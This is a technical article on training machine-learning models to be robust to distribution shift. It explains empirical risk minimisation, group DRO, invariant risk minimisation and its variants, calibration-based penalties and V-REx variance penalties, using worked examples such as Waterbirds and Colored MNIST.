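# Variance Penalties Across Synthetic Environments for Robustness to Unknown Distribution Shifts

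## Distribution shift, environments and penalised training

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. A model that tested well can start to make errors when a hospital buys a new scanner, or when a face recognition system moves to a building with different tenants. One family of methods tries to prevent this by comparing the model's performance across several versions of the data, called environments, and adding a penalty to the training objective when the model does better in some than in others. Researchers hope that a model whose performance varies little between known conditions will also perform well under conditions nobody anticipated. Often the dataset has no recorded environments, so researchers build synthetic ones from it.

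The procedure that these methods modify is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Take $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, and a loss $\ell$ that measures how wrong the model $f_\theta$ is on one example. ERM picks the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

A model with a low average loss can still fail on particular kinds of input. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine a collection of photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A model can reach a low average loss on this collection by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it will then fail on a cow standing on a beach. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training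 but its relation to the label can change. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, showed examples of this failure in a real recognition algorithm, which classified cows correctly on alpine pastures but missed or misclassified them on beaches.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard image network trained with ERM classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

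### What can shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels, $P(X,Y)$, factors into $P(X)$, how often each input occurs, and $P(Y\mid X)$, how labels depend on inputs. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, classify shifts by which factor changes. Under covariate shift, only $P(X)$ changes. For example, a clinic may start to see older patients while a given set of symptoms still points to the same illness. Under concept shift, $P(Y\mid X)$ changes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a revised treatment protocol, after which the same patient features lead to a different outcome. It also warns that the two kinds of shift can occur together, and that a remedy designed for only one is then insufficient. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through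 Explicit Environment Modeling*, describe pneumonia diagnosis from chest X-rays at several hospitals. If the hospitals apply different diagnostic criteria, the same image can carry different labels, and no processing of the image will remove the disagreement.

Whether a shift counts as covariate shift or concept shift can depend on what $X$ includes. If $X$ is the whole photograph, a cow on a beach is a covariate shift, since the picture is unusual but its correct label is not in doubt. If $X$ is only the background, which is in effect what the failing model uses, then $P(Y\mid X)$ has changed, which makes it a concept shift. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) also shows that the existing definition of concept shift breaks down when training and test inputs do not cover the same range, because an input that occurs in only one of the two has no second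 conditional distribution to compare.

A third kind of shift concerns which classes appear at all. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the term semantic shift for the arrival of classes that were absent from training. For some systems this is routine, since a face recognition system exists to handle people it has never seen. What can go wrong there is subtler, and Slavutsky and Benjamini (2023), in *Class Distribution Shifts in Zero-Shot Learning*, give it a precise form. Each class $c$ (a person, for instance) has some attribute $A$, such as hair colour. The training classes follow $P_C$ and the later ones $Q_C$, and the two differ only in how common each value of the attribute is:

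$$P_C(c)=\int P(c\mid a)\,P_A(a)\,da, \qquad Q_C(c)=\int P(c\mid a)\,Q_A(a)\,da.$$

In their illustration, 80% of the people in the training data are blond, compared with 10% of those the system is used on later. Only the mix of people changes, while the way images arise from a given person stays fixed.

### Environments, risk and the balancing penalty

An environment $e$ is a dataset, or the distribution $P_e$ behind it, that counts as one set of conditions. It might be one hospital, one scanner or one country. The risk of a model in that environment is its expected loss there:

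$$R_e(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

Suppose, following Arjovsky and colleagues, that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's. A model that recognises cows by the grass misses 20% of them in the first country and 10% in the second. Pooling the two sets in equal parts gives a single miss rate of 15%, which hides the difference between the countries. Standard practice tends to discard this information. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the handwritten digits in the original NIST collection came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers.

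Balancing methods keep the environments apart and minimise an objective that Slavutsky and Benjamini write in a general form:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{e} R_e(\theta) \;+\; \lambda\, B(\theta),$$

where in practice the average loss on the available data stands in for each risk. The balancing penalty $B$ typically grows when some measured quantity differs across environments, and the number $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much average performance training may give up to reduce it. With $\lambda=0$ and environments of equal size, the objective is ERM again.

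The main alternative to balancing is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the risk under the worst distribution in some chosen set. A common choice is every distribution within a certain distance of the training data, but the distance is hard to set. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, note that a set wide enough to include the relevant shifts may also contain ones that could never arise, while a narrower set may leave relevant ones out. Group DRO restricts the set to mixtures of known groups or environments. A mixture's risk is a weighted average, so it can never exceed that of its worst member, and the objective reduces to

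$$\min_\theta \max_e R_e(\theta).$$

Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO improves on ERM only if the model cannot fit its training data perfectly. They tested both methods on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. Both methods reduced the training loss to nearly zero and reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. With a strong penalty on the size of the network's weights, group DRO rose to 86.7% and ERM fell to 37.8%. A balancing penalty computed from training losses has the same problem, because the losses no longer vary once they are all zero.

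The two approaches can select different models. Suppose one model has risks of 0.10 and 0.28 in two environments, and another has a risk of 0.30 in both. ERM and group DRO each select the first, which has lower risk in both environments. An objective that adds $\lambda$ times the variance of the risks to their sum selects the second once $\lambda$ exceeds about 27. The second model is better if conditions keep moving in the same direction, because another step of the same size takes the first model's risk to 0.46 and leaves the second's at 0.30. If future data only mix the two known environments, the second model is worse. Balancing the risks is therefore a bet that later data will differ in the same direction as the training environments, but by more.

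### When nobody can name the attribute

With group labels, a simpler remedy than either of these is to give rare groups more weight. Sagawa and colleagues sampled every group equally often and raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 88.0%, close to the 91.4% they obtained with group DRO. On a language task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the same reweighting did slightly worse than ERM. The method also requires someone to know that the background is the problem and label it in each training image. The quality of the labels matters too. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), accuracies were generally lower with group labels from an automated tool than with true labels. The results of group DRO also fluctuated on some datasets, probably because the validation data held only two examples of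 each minority group.

For synthetic environments, a shift is unknown when the attribute that will change is neither named nor labelled. Researchers cannot reweight the data by that attribute or collect a dataset balanced on it, because no record contains its value. Yang and colleagues observe that classical corrections for covariate shift reweight the training data towards a specified test distribution, so these corrections do not help when the test distribution cannot be specified.

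Part of the missing information can sometimes be recovered from the trained model. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, applied a fixed perturbation to the training inputs of a fully trained model and found that predictions flipped far more often on examples that went against the spurious correlation. On Waterbirds, rebalancing the training data with the examples found this way raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using true group labels. This method relies on a feature that misleads the model about the labels of a fixed set of classes. The mix of people a face recognition system is used on can change without any such feature, and Slavutsky and Benjamini note that existing methods for shifts in class frequency assume the same classes before and after the shift.

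Krueger and colleagues state that no method generalises to every possible test distribution, so even a method for unknown shifts must assume something about which shifts may occur. Methods that use synthetic environments assume that the attribute that shifts already varies in the training data. If every person in the training set were blond, no subset or reweighting of it would produce a dark-haired majority.

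### Verification, contrastive loss and AUC

Slavutsky and Benjamini build synthetic environments for verification, the task of deciding whether two items belong to the same class. The classes may be absent from training, so this setting is also called zero-shot or open-world. An ordinary face classifier has one output for each person known in training, and so has none for a new person. *Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification*, by Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun, proposed learning a measure of similarity for tasks like this, where there are very many categories and they are not known during training.

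The model here is a representation $g$, a neural network that maps each item $z$ to a point. Write $d_g(z_i,z_j)$ for the distance between the points of two items, and let $y_{ij}=1$ if the items share a class and $0$ if they do not. Training commonly uses the contrastive loss, which Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, introduced with the labels coded the other way round and a factor of one half. In the version of Slavutsky and Benjamini it reads

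$$\ell = y_{ij}\,d_g(z_i,z_j)^2 + (1-y_{ij})\,\max\{0,\; m-d_g(z_i,z_j)\}^2.$$

A same-class pair adds the square of its distance to the loss, so training pulls the pair together. A different-class pair adds to the loss only while its distance is less than the margin $m$, so training stops pushing the pair apart once it reaches that distance. Hadsell and colleagues explain that without this second term, the network could reach zero loss by mapping every item to the same point.

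A change in the mix of classes harms performance through the different-class pairs. If 20% of the people in training have dark hair, both people are dark-haired in about 4% of random pairs of different people. If the share rises to 90% in use, the figure is 81%, so most comparisons are then of a kind that was rare in ERM's training data.

To judge a representation, researchers usually report the AUC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In verification it is the probability that a randomly chosen same-class pair is closer together than a randomly chosen different-class pair:

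$$\text{AUC}(g)=P\big(d_g(z_i,z_j)<d_g(z_u,z_v)\;\big|\;y_{ij}=1,\;y_{uv}=0\big).$$

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this reading of the area to radiologists and showed how to estimate it. The estimate is the average score over all pairs containing one case of each kind, where a pair scores 1 if it is ordered correctly, ½ if it is tied and 0 if it is ordered wrongly. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

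Suppose two same-class pairs lie at distances 0.2 and 0.6, and two different-class pairs at 0.5 and 0.9. The same-class pair is closer in three of the four comparisons, all except 0.6 against 0.5, so the AUC is 0.75. With a margin of 1, the average contrastive loss over the four pairs is 0.165. Halving every distance preserves the order of the pairs, so the AUC stays at 0.75, but the loss rises to about 0.241. Two environments can therefore differ in loss even when the model separates classes equally well in both, in which case a penalty on differences between environments is positive if computed from the loss but zero if computed from the AUC.

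Three choices define a balancing method: where its environments come from, what it measures in each one, and how it penalises the differences. The environments may come with the data or be constructed by sampling, reweighting or splitting. Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) measures the loss, VarAUC measures a smooth approximation of the AUC, and both penalise the variance of that quantity across environments. The practical version of invariant risk minimisation (IRM) measures a gradient, used to test whether one classifier is optimal in every environment, and penalises its size in each environment.

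## How invariant risk minimisation works and where it breaks

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) treats a model as two parts. A representation $\Phi$ turns each input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. Training searches for features on which a single classifier is the best possible one in every environment at once. Arjovsky and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem with two levels:

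$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

The outer level minimises total risk. The inner level restricts the search to pairs of features and classifier for which no other classifier using the same features would have a lower risk in any environment.

In the cow and camel example, suppose there are equal numbers of each animal, and that 80% of cows and 20% of camels stand on grass in one country, compared with 90% and 10% in another. If the only feature is the background colour, a green background means a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second, so no single classifier gives the best probability in both.

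For squared error and cross-entropy, the best prediction from a given feature value is the average label among the examples that have it. With these losses the constraint is therefore equivalent to

$$\mathbb{E}_{e}[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h]=\mathbb{E}_{e'}[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h]$$

for every pair of environments and every feature value $h$ that occurs in both. The condition concerns what a feature value implies about the label, not how well the model performs. A model can meet it and still have a higher risk in one environment than in another, for instance because the labels there are noisier.

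### A linear example

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with three variables, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$X_1\sim N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y=X_1+N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2=Y+N(0,1).$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, and the task is to predict $Y$. Least-squares regression gives these coefficients:

| Regression of $Y$ on | Coefficient | $\sigma^2=10$ | $\sigma^2=20$ |
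|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ alone | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ alone | $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tfrac12)$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both: on $X_1$ | $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| Both: on $X_2$ | $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ | 0.909 | 0.952 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ alone has the same coefficient in both environments. ERM on equal amounts of data from each would give $0.0625X_1+0.9375X_2$, whose mean squared error is below 1 in both, whereas predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone has an error of 10 in one and 20 in the other. IRM predicts from $X_1$ alone despite its larger errors, to protect against a change in $X_2$. In an environment that sets $X_2$ to a million regardless of $Y$, the ERM prediction is off by more than 900,000, while the prediction from $X_1$ is as good as before. Group DRO doesn't protect against this change. Arjovsky and colleagues show that its solution also minimises some weighted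 average of the training risks, and in this example minimising any such average gives $X_2$ a coefficient above 0.9.

The variable IRM keeps is the direct cause of $Y$. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) generalises this result under a stricter definition of invariance, which requires the whole distribution of $Y$ given the features, not only its mean, to match across environments. Under two conditions on the environments, a set of variables is invariant exactly when it contains every direct cause of $Y$ and nothing that $Y$ influences. Several sets can qualify, since adding a cause of $X_1$ to an invariant set leaves it invariant. The smallest such set contains only the direct causes.

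Invariant risk minimisation assumes that the average of $Y$ given its causes is the same in every environment. If it differs, as when hospitals apply different diagnostic criteria, there may be no useful invariant predictor.

### From IRM to IRMv1

The two-level problem is hard to solve because checking each constraint means solving another optimisation problem. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraints with a penalty on how far $w$ is from optimal in each environment.

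*Invariant Risk Minimization* first considers penalising the distance between $w$ and the environment's own least-squares classifier, but this distance is a poor measure. Suppose the features are $X_1$ and $cX_2$, and IRM should find the representation with $c=0$. As $c$ shrinks, the least-squares classifier compensates with an ever larger coefficient on the second feature, so the penalty becomes very large near the correct answer. The paper instead penalises the squared difference between the two sides of the equations that the least-squares classifier solves, $\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi\Phi^\top]w=\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi Y]$. This penalty varies smoothly with $c$ and is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal.

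A loophole remains. Halving every feature and doubling $w$ leaves the predictions unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter, so training could drive it to zero without learning anything. Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing $w$. They show that for linear models a single number is enough, and set it to 1, which makes $\Phi$ the whole predictor. The difference between the two sides is then the gradient of the risk with respect to $w$, up to a constant, and a gradient exists for other losses too. The result is IRMv1:

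$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1.0}\,R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2.$$

The penalty measures whether multiplying all the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the risk in any environment. If it would, the outputs are on the wrong scale in that environment and the gradient is not zero. For a loss of half the squared error, the gradient is $\mathbb{E}_e[(\Phi(X)-Y)\,\Phi(X)]$. The ERM predictor from the linear example has a gradient of 0.293 in the first environment, where its outputs are too large, and −0.293 in the second, where they are too small. These gradients cancel in the pooled data, but not in the penalty, which squares each one before adding them.

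For any predictor $aX_1+bX_2$ in that example, the gradient is

$$\sigma^2\big[(a+b)^2+b^2-a-2b\big]+b^2.$$

This can be zero for two different values of $\sigma^2$ only if $b=0$ and $a$ is 0 or 1. So the only predictors with no penalty are $X_1$ and the constant zero, and $X_1$ has the lower risk. Two environments are enough for IRMv1 to work here. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) describes a variant that also penalises the variance of the squared gradients across environments.

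### Errors that cancel

IRM requires the model's output to match the average label at every feature value. IRMv1 requires only that one weighted average of the errors be zero in each environment, so outputs that are too high for some inputs can offset outputs that are too low for others. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that this difference matters even in problems very close to the one Arjovsky and colleagues used to demonstrate the method.

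That problem is Colored MNIST. Each image shows a handwritten digit, and the label gives the digit's group, 0–4 or 5–9, but a random 25% of labels are wrong. Each image is red or green, and the colour disagrees with the label in 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Kamath and colleagues reduce each image to two values of ±1, one for the digit group and one for the colour, and solve the problem exactly. ERM predicts from the colour and gets 90% of test cases wrong. IRM uses only the digit, and so does IRMv1 when $\lambda$ is very large.

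They then change the numbers. The label is now wrong for 10% of images, and the colour disagrees with it in 20% and 25% of training images. For a digit that points to the label +1, the three methods give these outputs and losses:

| Method | Output if the colour agrees with the digit | Output if it disagrees | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
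| IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, $\lambda\to\infty$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on the colour more than ERM does. When digit and colour disagree, the correct average label is 0.38 in the first training environment and 0.50 in the second, but IRMv1 outputs 0.29, which is too low in both. When they agree, the correct values are 0.95 and 0.93, and IRMv1 outputs 0.96, which is slightly too high. Agreement is more common and the outputs there are larger, so the two errors cancel exactly in each environment. Adding more environments does not help if the colour disagrees with the label in fewer than 28% of images in each.

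All three predictors choose the same label for every input, so the damage is to the model's confidence and not its accuracy. The damage was also milder when Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on real images with these settings. IRMv1 performed about as well as ERM, although the failure became clearer in a network that processed digit and colour separately.

IRM can still fail when the full problem is solved. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two invariant features, where IRM can use only one of them. The first always gives a loss of 0.47, and the second gives $0.47+0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ depends on the environment. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second feature, which gives a higher loss than the first wherever $\theta$ is positive.

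### Calibration in every environment

One way to stop such cancellation is to check the errors at each level of output separately. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed rates, so that 90% of the cases given a probability of 0.9 are positive. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) describe a classifier that predicts illness with probability 0.9 for a group of patients, when the true rate is 0.85 in one hospital and 0.95 in another. This difference suggests that the classifier relies on an unstable relationship. They prove that a binary classifier calibrated in every environment satisfies the invariance condition, with the classifier's output as the feature. Conversely, the output of any invariant classifier can be transformed so that it is calibrated in every environment, with no increase in squared error.

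Their penalty, Calibration Loss Over Environments (CLOvE), is

$$\sum_e\frac{1}{m_e^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i-f_i)(c_j-f_j)\,k(f_i,f_j),$$

where $m_e$ is the number of examples in environment $e$, $f_i$ is the model's confidence in its answer on example $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a typical choice of the function $k$, which is large when two confidences are close, overconfidence at one level cannot make up for underconfidence at a distant one. In the two-value problem where IRMv1 fails, the CLOvE penalty is zero only for the invariant predictor and a constant one, and the ordinary loss rules out the constant.

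Wald and colleagues also trained 100 models on Colored MNIST with each of ERM, IRM and CLOvE. Average calibration error on held-out data from the training environments correlated at −0.92 with test accuracy, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty. Calibration may therefore help in choosing between models, even when it isn't used to train them. CLOvE also improved several models on real-world benchmarks, but the supporting theory covers only linear models and unlimited data.

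### Comparing outputs for a given label

Huh and Baidya propose a different repair in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*. With squared error, IRM requires $\mathbb{E}_e[Y\mid o]=o$ in each environment, where $o$ is the model's output. The left-hand side matches across environments only because the right-hand side is the same in all of them. IRMv1 weakens this condition to $\mathbb{E}_e[oY]=\mathbb{E}_e[o^2]$. Here the right-hand side can differ between environments, so meeting the condition in each one no longer makes the left-hand sides match.

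Huh and Baidya reverse the roles of the output $o$ and the label $Y$ and compare environments directly, requiring $\mathbb{E}_e[o\mid Y]$ to be the same in all of them. They call this MRI, as the mirror image of IRM. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires $\mathbb{E}_e[oY]$ to be equal across environments. For a linear model, this constraint is a linear equation in the weights, so the training problem is convex. In a small example with one invariant and one spurious feature, IRMv1 had four solutions, one of which used the spurious feature and had a lower training loss than the invariant predictor. The invariant predictor was the only solution for MRI-v1.

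MRI-v1's gain over IRMv1 on images depended on the task. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) compares the two methods on two versions of the coloured digits, using the same solver for both. On one version, test risk was 0.47 for IRMv1 and 0.29 for MRI-v1, compared with 0.73 for ERM and 0.24 for an oracle baseline. On the other, it was 0.69 for IRMv1 and 0.64 for MRI-v1, compared with 1.44 for ERM and 0.58 for the oracle. A model that gives every image a probability of one half would match IRMv1's 0.69.

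MRI-v1 requires the distribution of labels to be the same in all environments. The linear example above violates this requirement because the variance of $Y$ changes. The average of $X_1Y$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so MRI-v1 would exclude the predictor that IRMv1 correctly finds.

### How many environments IRM needs

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) derives how many environments IRM needs. It assumes that some features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while $d_e$ spurious features have averages that depend on the environment. If the inputs are a linear function of all these features and there are more than $d_e$ environments, then under mild conditions every non-trivial linear solution to the IRM problem ignores the spurious features. With $d_e$ environments or fewer, there is a solution that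 uses spurious features and has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor, so it scores better on the IRM objective.

The reason is that spurious features can vary separately while some combination of them stays stable. Suppose two spurious features have averages of $2y$ and $y$ in one environment and $y$ and $2y$ in another, where $y=\pm1$ is the label, and each has a variance of 1. Their sum has an average of $3y$ and a variance of 2 in both environments, so it looks like an invariant feature. In a third environment with averages of $2y$ and $2y$, the sum would have an average of $4y$, which would show that it isn't invariant.

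The other linear guarantees have similar requirements. The guarantee for MRI-v1 needs more environments than spurious features, and the main theorem for CLOvE needs more than twice as many. For images, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect the number of spurious features to be far larger than the number of environments. Arjovsky and colleagues found that two or three environments were often enough in their experiments, but those experiments used simple synthetic shifts.

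Researchers can make as many synthetic environments as they like, but the environments must also differ in the right way. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random subsets of a large dataset follow the same distribution and so add no useful diversity, and that splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can create spurious correlations and destroy the invariance. Simulations in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) support the first point. With a single invariant variable to find, two identical environments gave poor results however large the sample, and adding different environments improved the results.

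### Nonlinear models

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor can have almost no penalty without being invariant. They draw a ball around the typical spurious features of each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of its data. Inside the balls their predictor uses only the invariant features, and outside them it behaves like ERM. The fraction of training data outside is at most

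$$p_\epsilon=\exp\{-d_e\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\},$$

where $\epsilon>1$ sets the size of the balls. With $\epsilon=2$ and 100 spurious features, this is about four examples in a million. The penalty shrinks roughly with the square of this fraction, so in practice nobody could tell the predictor from an invariant one using training data. If a new environment is far enough from all the training ones, nearly all of its data lie outside the balls, and the model does no better there than ERM. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, it gets almost everything wrong.

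The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but it does not show that training would find it, and there is no obvious reason a network would learn this particular patchwork. The theorem does mean that a small penalty on the training environments is not evidence that a predictor is invariant far from them. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the argument to several alternatives to IRM, including penalties on the variance of risks.

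### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The guarantees above assume unlimited data. With finite samples, environments also differ by chance, so usually no useful predictor is exactly invariant. Kamath and colleagues imitated this by changing the error rates in a three-environment version of the two-value problem by at most half a percentage point. With an infinitely strong penalty, this changed the solution from the correct predictor to the constant zero. The penalty must be strong enough to discourage spurious features but not so strong that it removes every feature, and they knew of no principled way to choose $\lambda$. Arjovsky and colleagues had used test accuracy to choose the settings for IRMv1 in the original Colored MNIST experiments.

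More recent theory explains why a moderate penalty tends to leave some of the spurious feature in place. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, study a small model in which the weight on a feature is the product of two parameters. When that weight is small, the IRMv1 gradient is roughly proportional to it, so the squared gradient is of fourth order in the parameters. For a fourth-order penalty in their simplest case, the final weight on a spurious feature is

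$$|\beta|=\frac{|a|-\mu}{m+\lambda\gamma}\quad\text{if } |a|>\mu,$$

where $a$ is how well the feature predicts the label, $\mu$ is the strength of weight decay, $m$ is the curvature of the loss and $\gamma$ is how much the feature varies with the environment. With $a=0.5$, $\mu=0.1$ and $m=\gamma=1$, the weight is 0.4 without a penalty and still 0.04 at $\lambda=9$. A second-order penalty would remove it completely at $\lambda=2.4$. The IRMv1 penalty also has higher-order terms, from which Wang and colleagues predict that the weight may rise and fall as $\lambda$ grows and then drop sharply. Their experiments with small networks showed such irregular paths, which makes it risky to tune $\lambda$ by trying a few values.

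*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that deciding whether a non-trivial linear invariant predictor exists is NP-hard, even with two environments. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can decide this in every case, so a better optimiser for IRM would not be enough in general. This is a worst-case result, and particular problems can still be easy, as the linear example was.

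### No expected gain under covariate shift

Even where IRM works as intended, it may not improve on ERM. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang et al., 2020) compares the two methods under different kinds of shift. Under pure covariate shift, the average label for a given input is the same in every environment, so the full input already satisfies the invariance condition. With enough data, both methods learn the same predictor, $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$. The theoretical bounds on how much data they need are also similar, although IRM must also estimate its penalty accurately.

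IRM has an advantage when a hidden common cause links a spurious feature to the label, or when the label influences the feature, as $Y$ influences $X_2$ in the linear example. In these cases, ERM keeps using the spurious feature even with unlimited data, whereas IRM comes close to the right predictor in the linear and polynomial models that Ahuja and colleagues analyse. In their tests on four versions of Colored MNIST, IRM did much better than ERM on the three with hidden common causes or colours influenced by the label, and neither method was clearly better on the one with covariate shift.

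Ahuja and colleagues note that many datasets may belong to the last type, because people label images by looking at them and deciding what they show. This analysis therefore gives no reason to expect IRM to rely on the grass any less than ERM does in the example of the cow on the beach.

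## How V-REx penalises the variance of losses

Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) directly penalises the variance of risks across environments. Risks can differ because the distribution of inputs changes or because the relationship between inputs and labels changes. V-REx can therefore respond to covariate shift, where IRM is not expected to outperform ERM. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* derives V-REx from a related method, minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx), which makes it easier to see what kind of shift the penalty guards against.

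### Extrapolating beyond mixtures

In the mixtures that group DRO considers, each of the $m$ training environments has a weight $q_e$, the weights sum to 1 and none is negative. MM-REx keeps the sum at 1 but allows each weight to fall as low as $-\alpha$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\sum_e q_e=1,\ q_e\ge-\alpha}\ \sum_{e=1}^{m} q_e R_e(\theta).$$

The maximum gives the lowest allowed weight to every environment except the one with the highest risk, which takes the remainder. It therefore equals

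$$(1+m\alpha)\max_e R_e(\theta)-\alpha\sum_e R_e(\theta).$$

With $\alpha=0$ this is group DRO. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, so does the objective, unless the risks are all equal.

Risk is linear in the data distribution, so negative weights extrapolate beyond mixtures of the environments. Suppose a model errs on 10% of examples in one environment and 20% in another. No mixture of the two has an error rate above 20%. Weights of −1 and 2 give 30%, which is the error rate in an environment shifted from the second by the same amount and in the same direction as the second is from the first.

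Some of these combinations cannot exist as real environments. If one kind of image makes up 30% of the first environment and 10% of the second, the same weights give it a share of −10%. MM-REx can therefore optimise for conditions that will never occur.

### The variance penalty and its gradient

V-REx replaces the worst case with a penalty on the variance of the risks:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m),\qquad \mathrm{Var}=\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^{m}(R_e-\bar R)^2,$$

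where $\bar R$ is the mean risk. Krueger and colleagues found this version simpler, more stable and more effective than MM-REx.

The gradient shows what the penalty does during training. Changing one risk also changes the mean, but the effect through the mean cancels because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The derivative of the variance with respect to $R_e$ is therefore $\frac2m(R_e-\bar R)$, and the gradient of the whole objective is

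$$\sum_{e=1}^{m}\Big[1+\frac{2\beta}{m}(R_e-\bar R)\Big]\nabla_\theta R_e.$$

V-REx thus trains on a weighted sum of the environments' gradients, with more weight on those where the model does worse. For two environments with risks of 0.2 and 0.4, the weights are:

| $\beta$ | Weight on the easy environment (risk 0.2) | Weight on the hard environment (risk 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 |
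| 20 | −1 | 3 |

At $\beta=10$, the easy environment's gradient has zero weight in the update. At $\beta=20$, its weight is negative, so its term in the update pushes its risk up. That risk may still fall if the two environments' gradients point in similar directions, because the hard environment's weight is three times as large in magnitude. If the gradients conflict, the update worsens performance in the easy environment, which brings the two risks closer together.

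The weights always sum to $m$, so each update is a step on an affine combination of the risks, as in MM-REx. The MM-REx weights depend only on which environment is worst and jump when a different environment becomes the worst, whereas the V-REx weights return smoothly to 1 as the gap between the risks closes. With $\beta=20$ and a gap of 0.05 instead of 0.2, they are 0.5 and 1.5. An environment's weight is negative only when its risk is more than $m/(2\beta)$ below the mean.

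Penalising the variance also limits the worst risk. *ProME* (2026), which applies the penalty to environments inferred from the data, proves that with $K$ environments

$$\max_e R_e\le\bar R+\sqrt{(K-1)\,\mathrm{Var}}.$$

If five environments have a mean risk of 0.3 and the standard deviation of their risks is 0.05, none can have a risk above 0.4. This bound applies directly only to the environments in the penalty. With an added error term, it also applies to another group of data that closely resembles one of them.

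### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST, the set of red and green digits described earlier, gives the penalty a feature to reject. A model could follow the colour alone or the shape of the digit alone:

| Rule | Error, training 1 | Error, training 2 | Sum | Variance | Error, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.0025 | 0.90 |
| Shape | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

ERM and group DRO both select colour, which has the lower error in each training environment. The V-REx objective is $0.30+0.0025\beta$ for colour and 0.50 for shape, so V-REx selects shape once $\beta$ exceeds 80. MM-REx does so once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5. The task fits the assumption behind the method exactly, because the test environment is an extrapolation of the training ones, with weights of 8 and −7 turning colour's error rates of 0.2 and 0.1 into 0.9.

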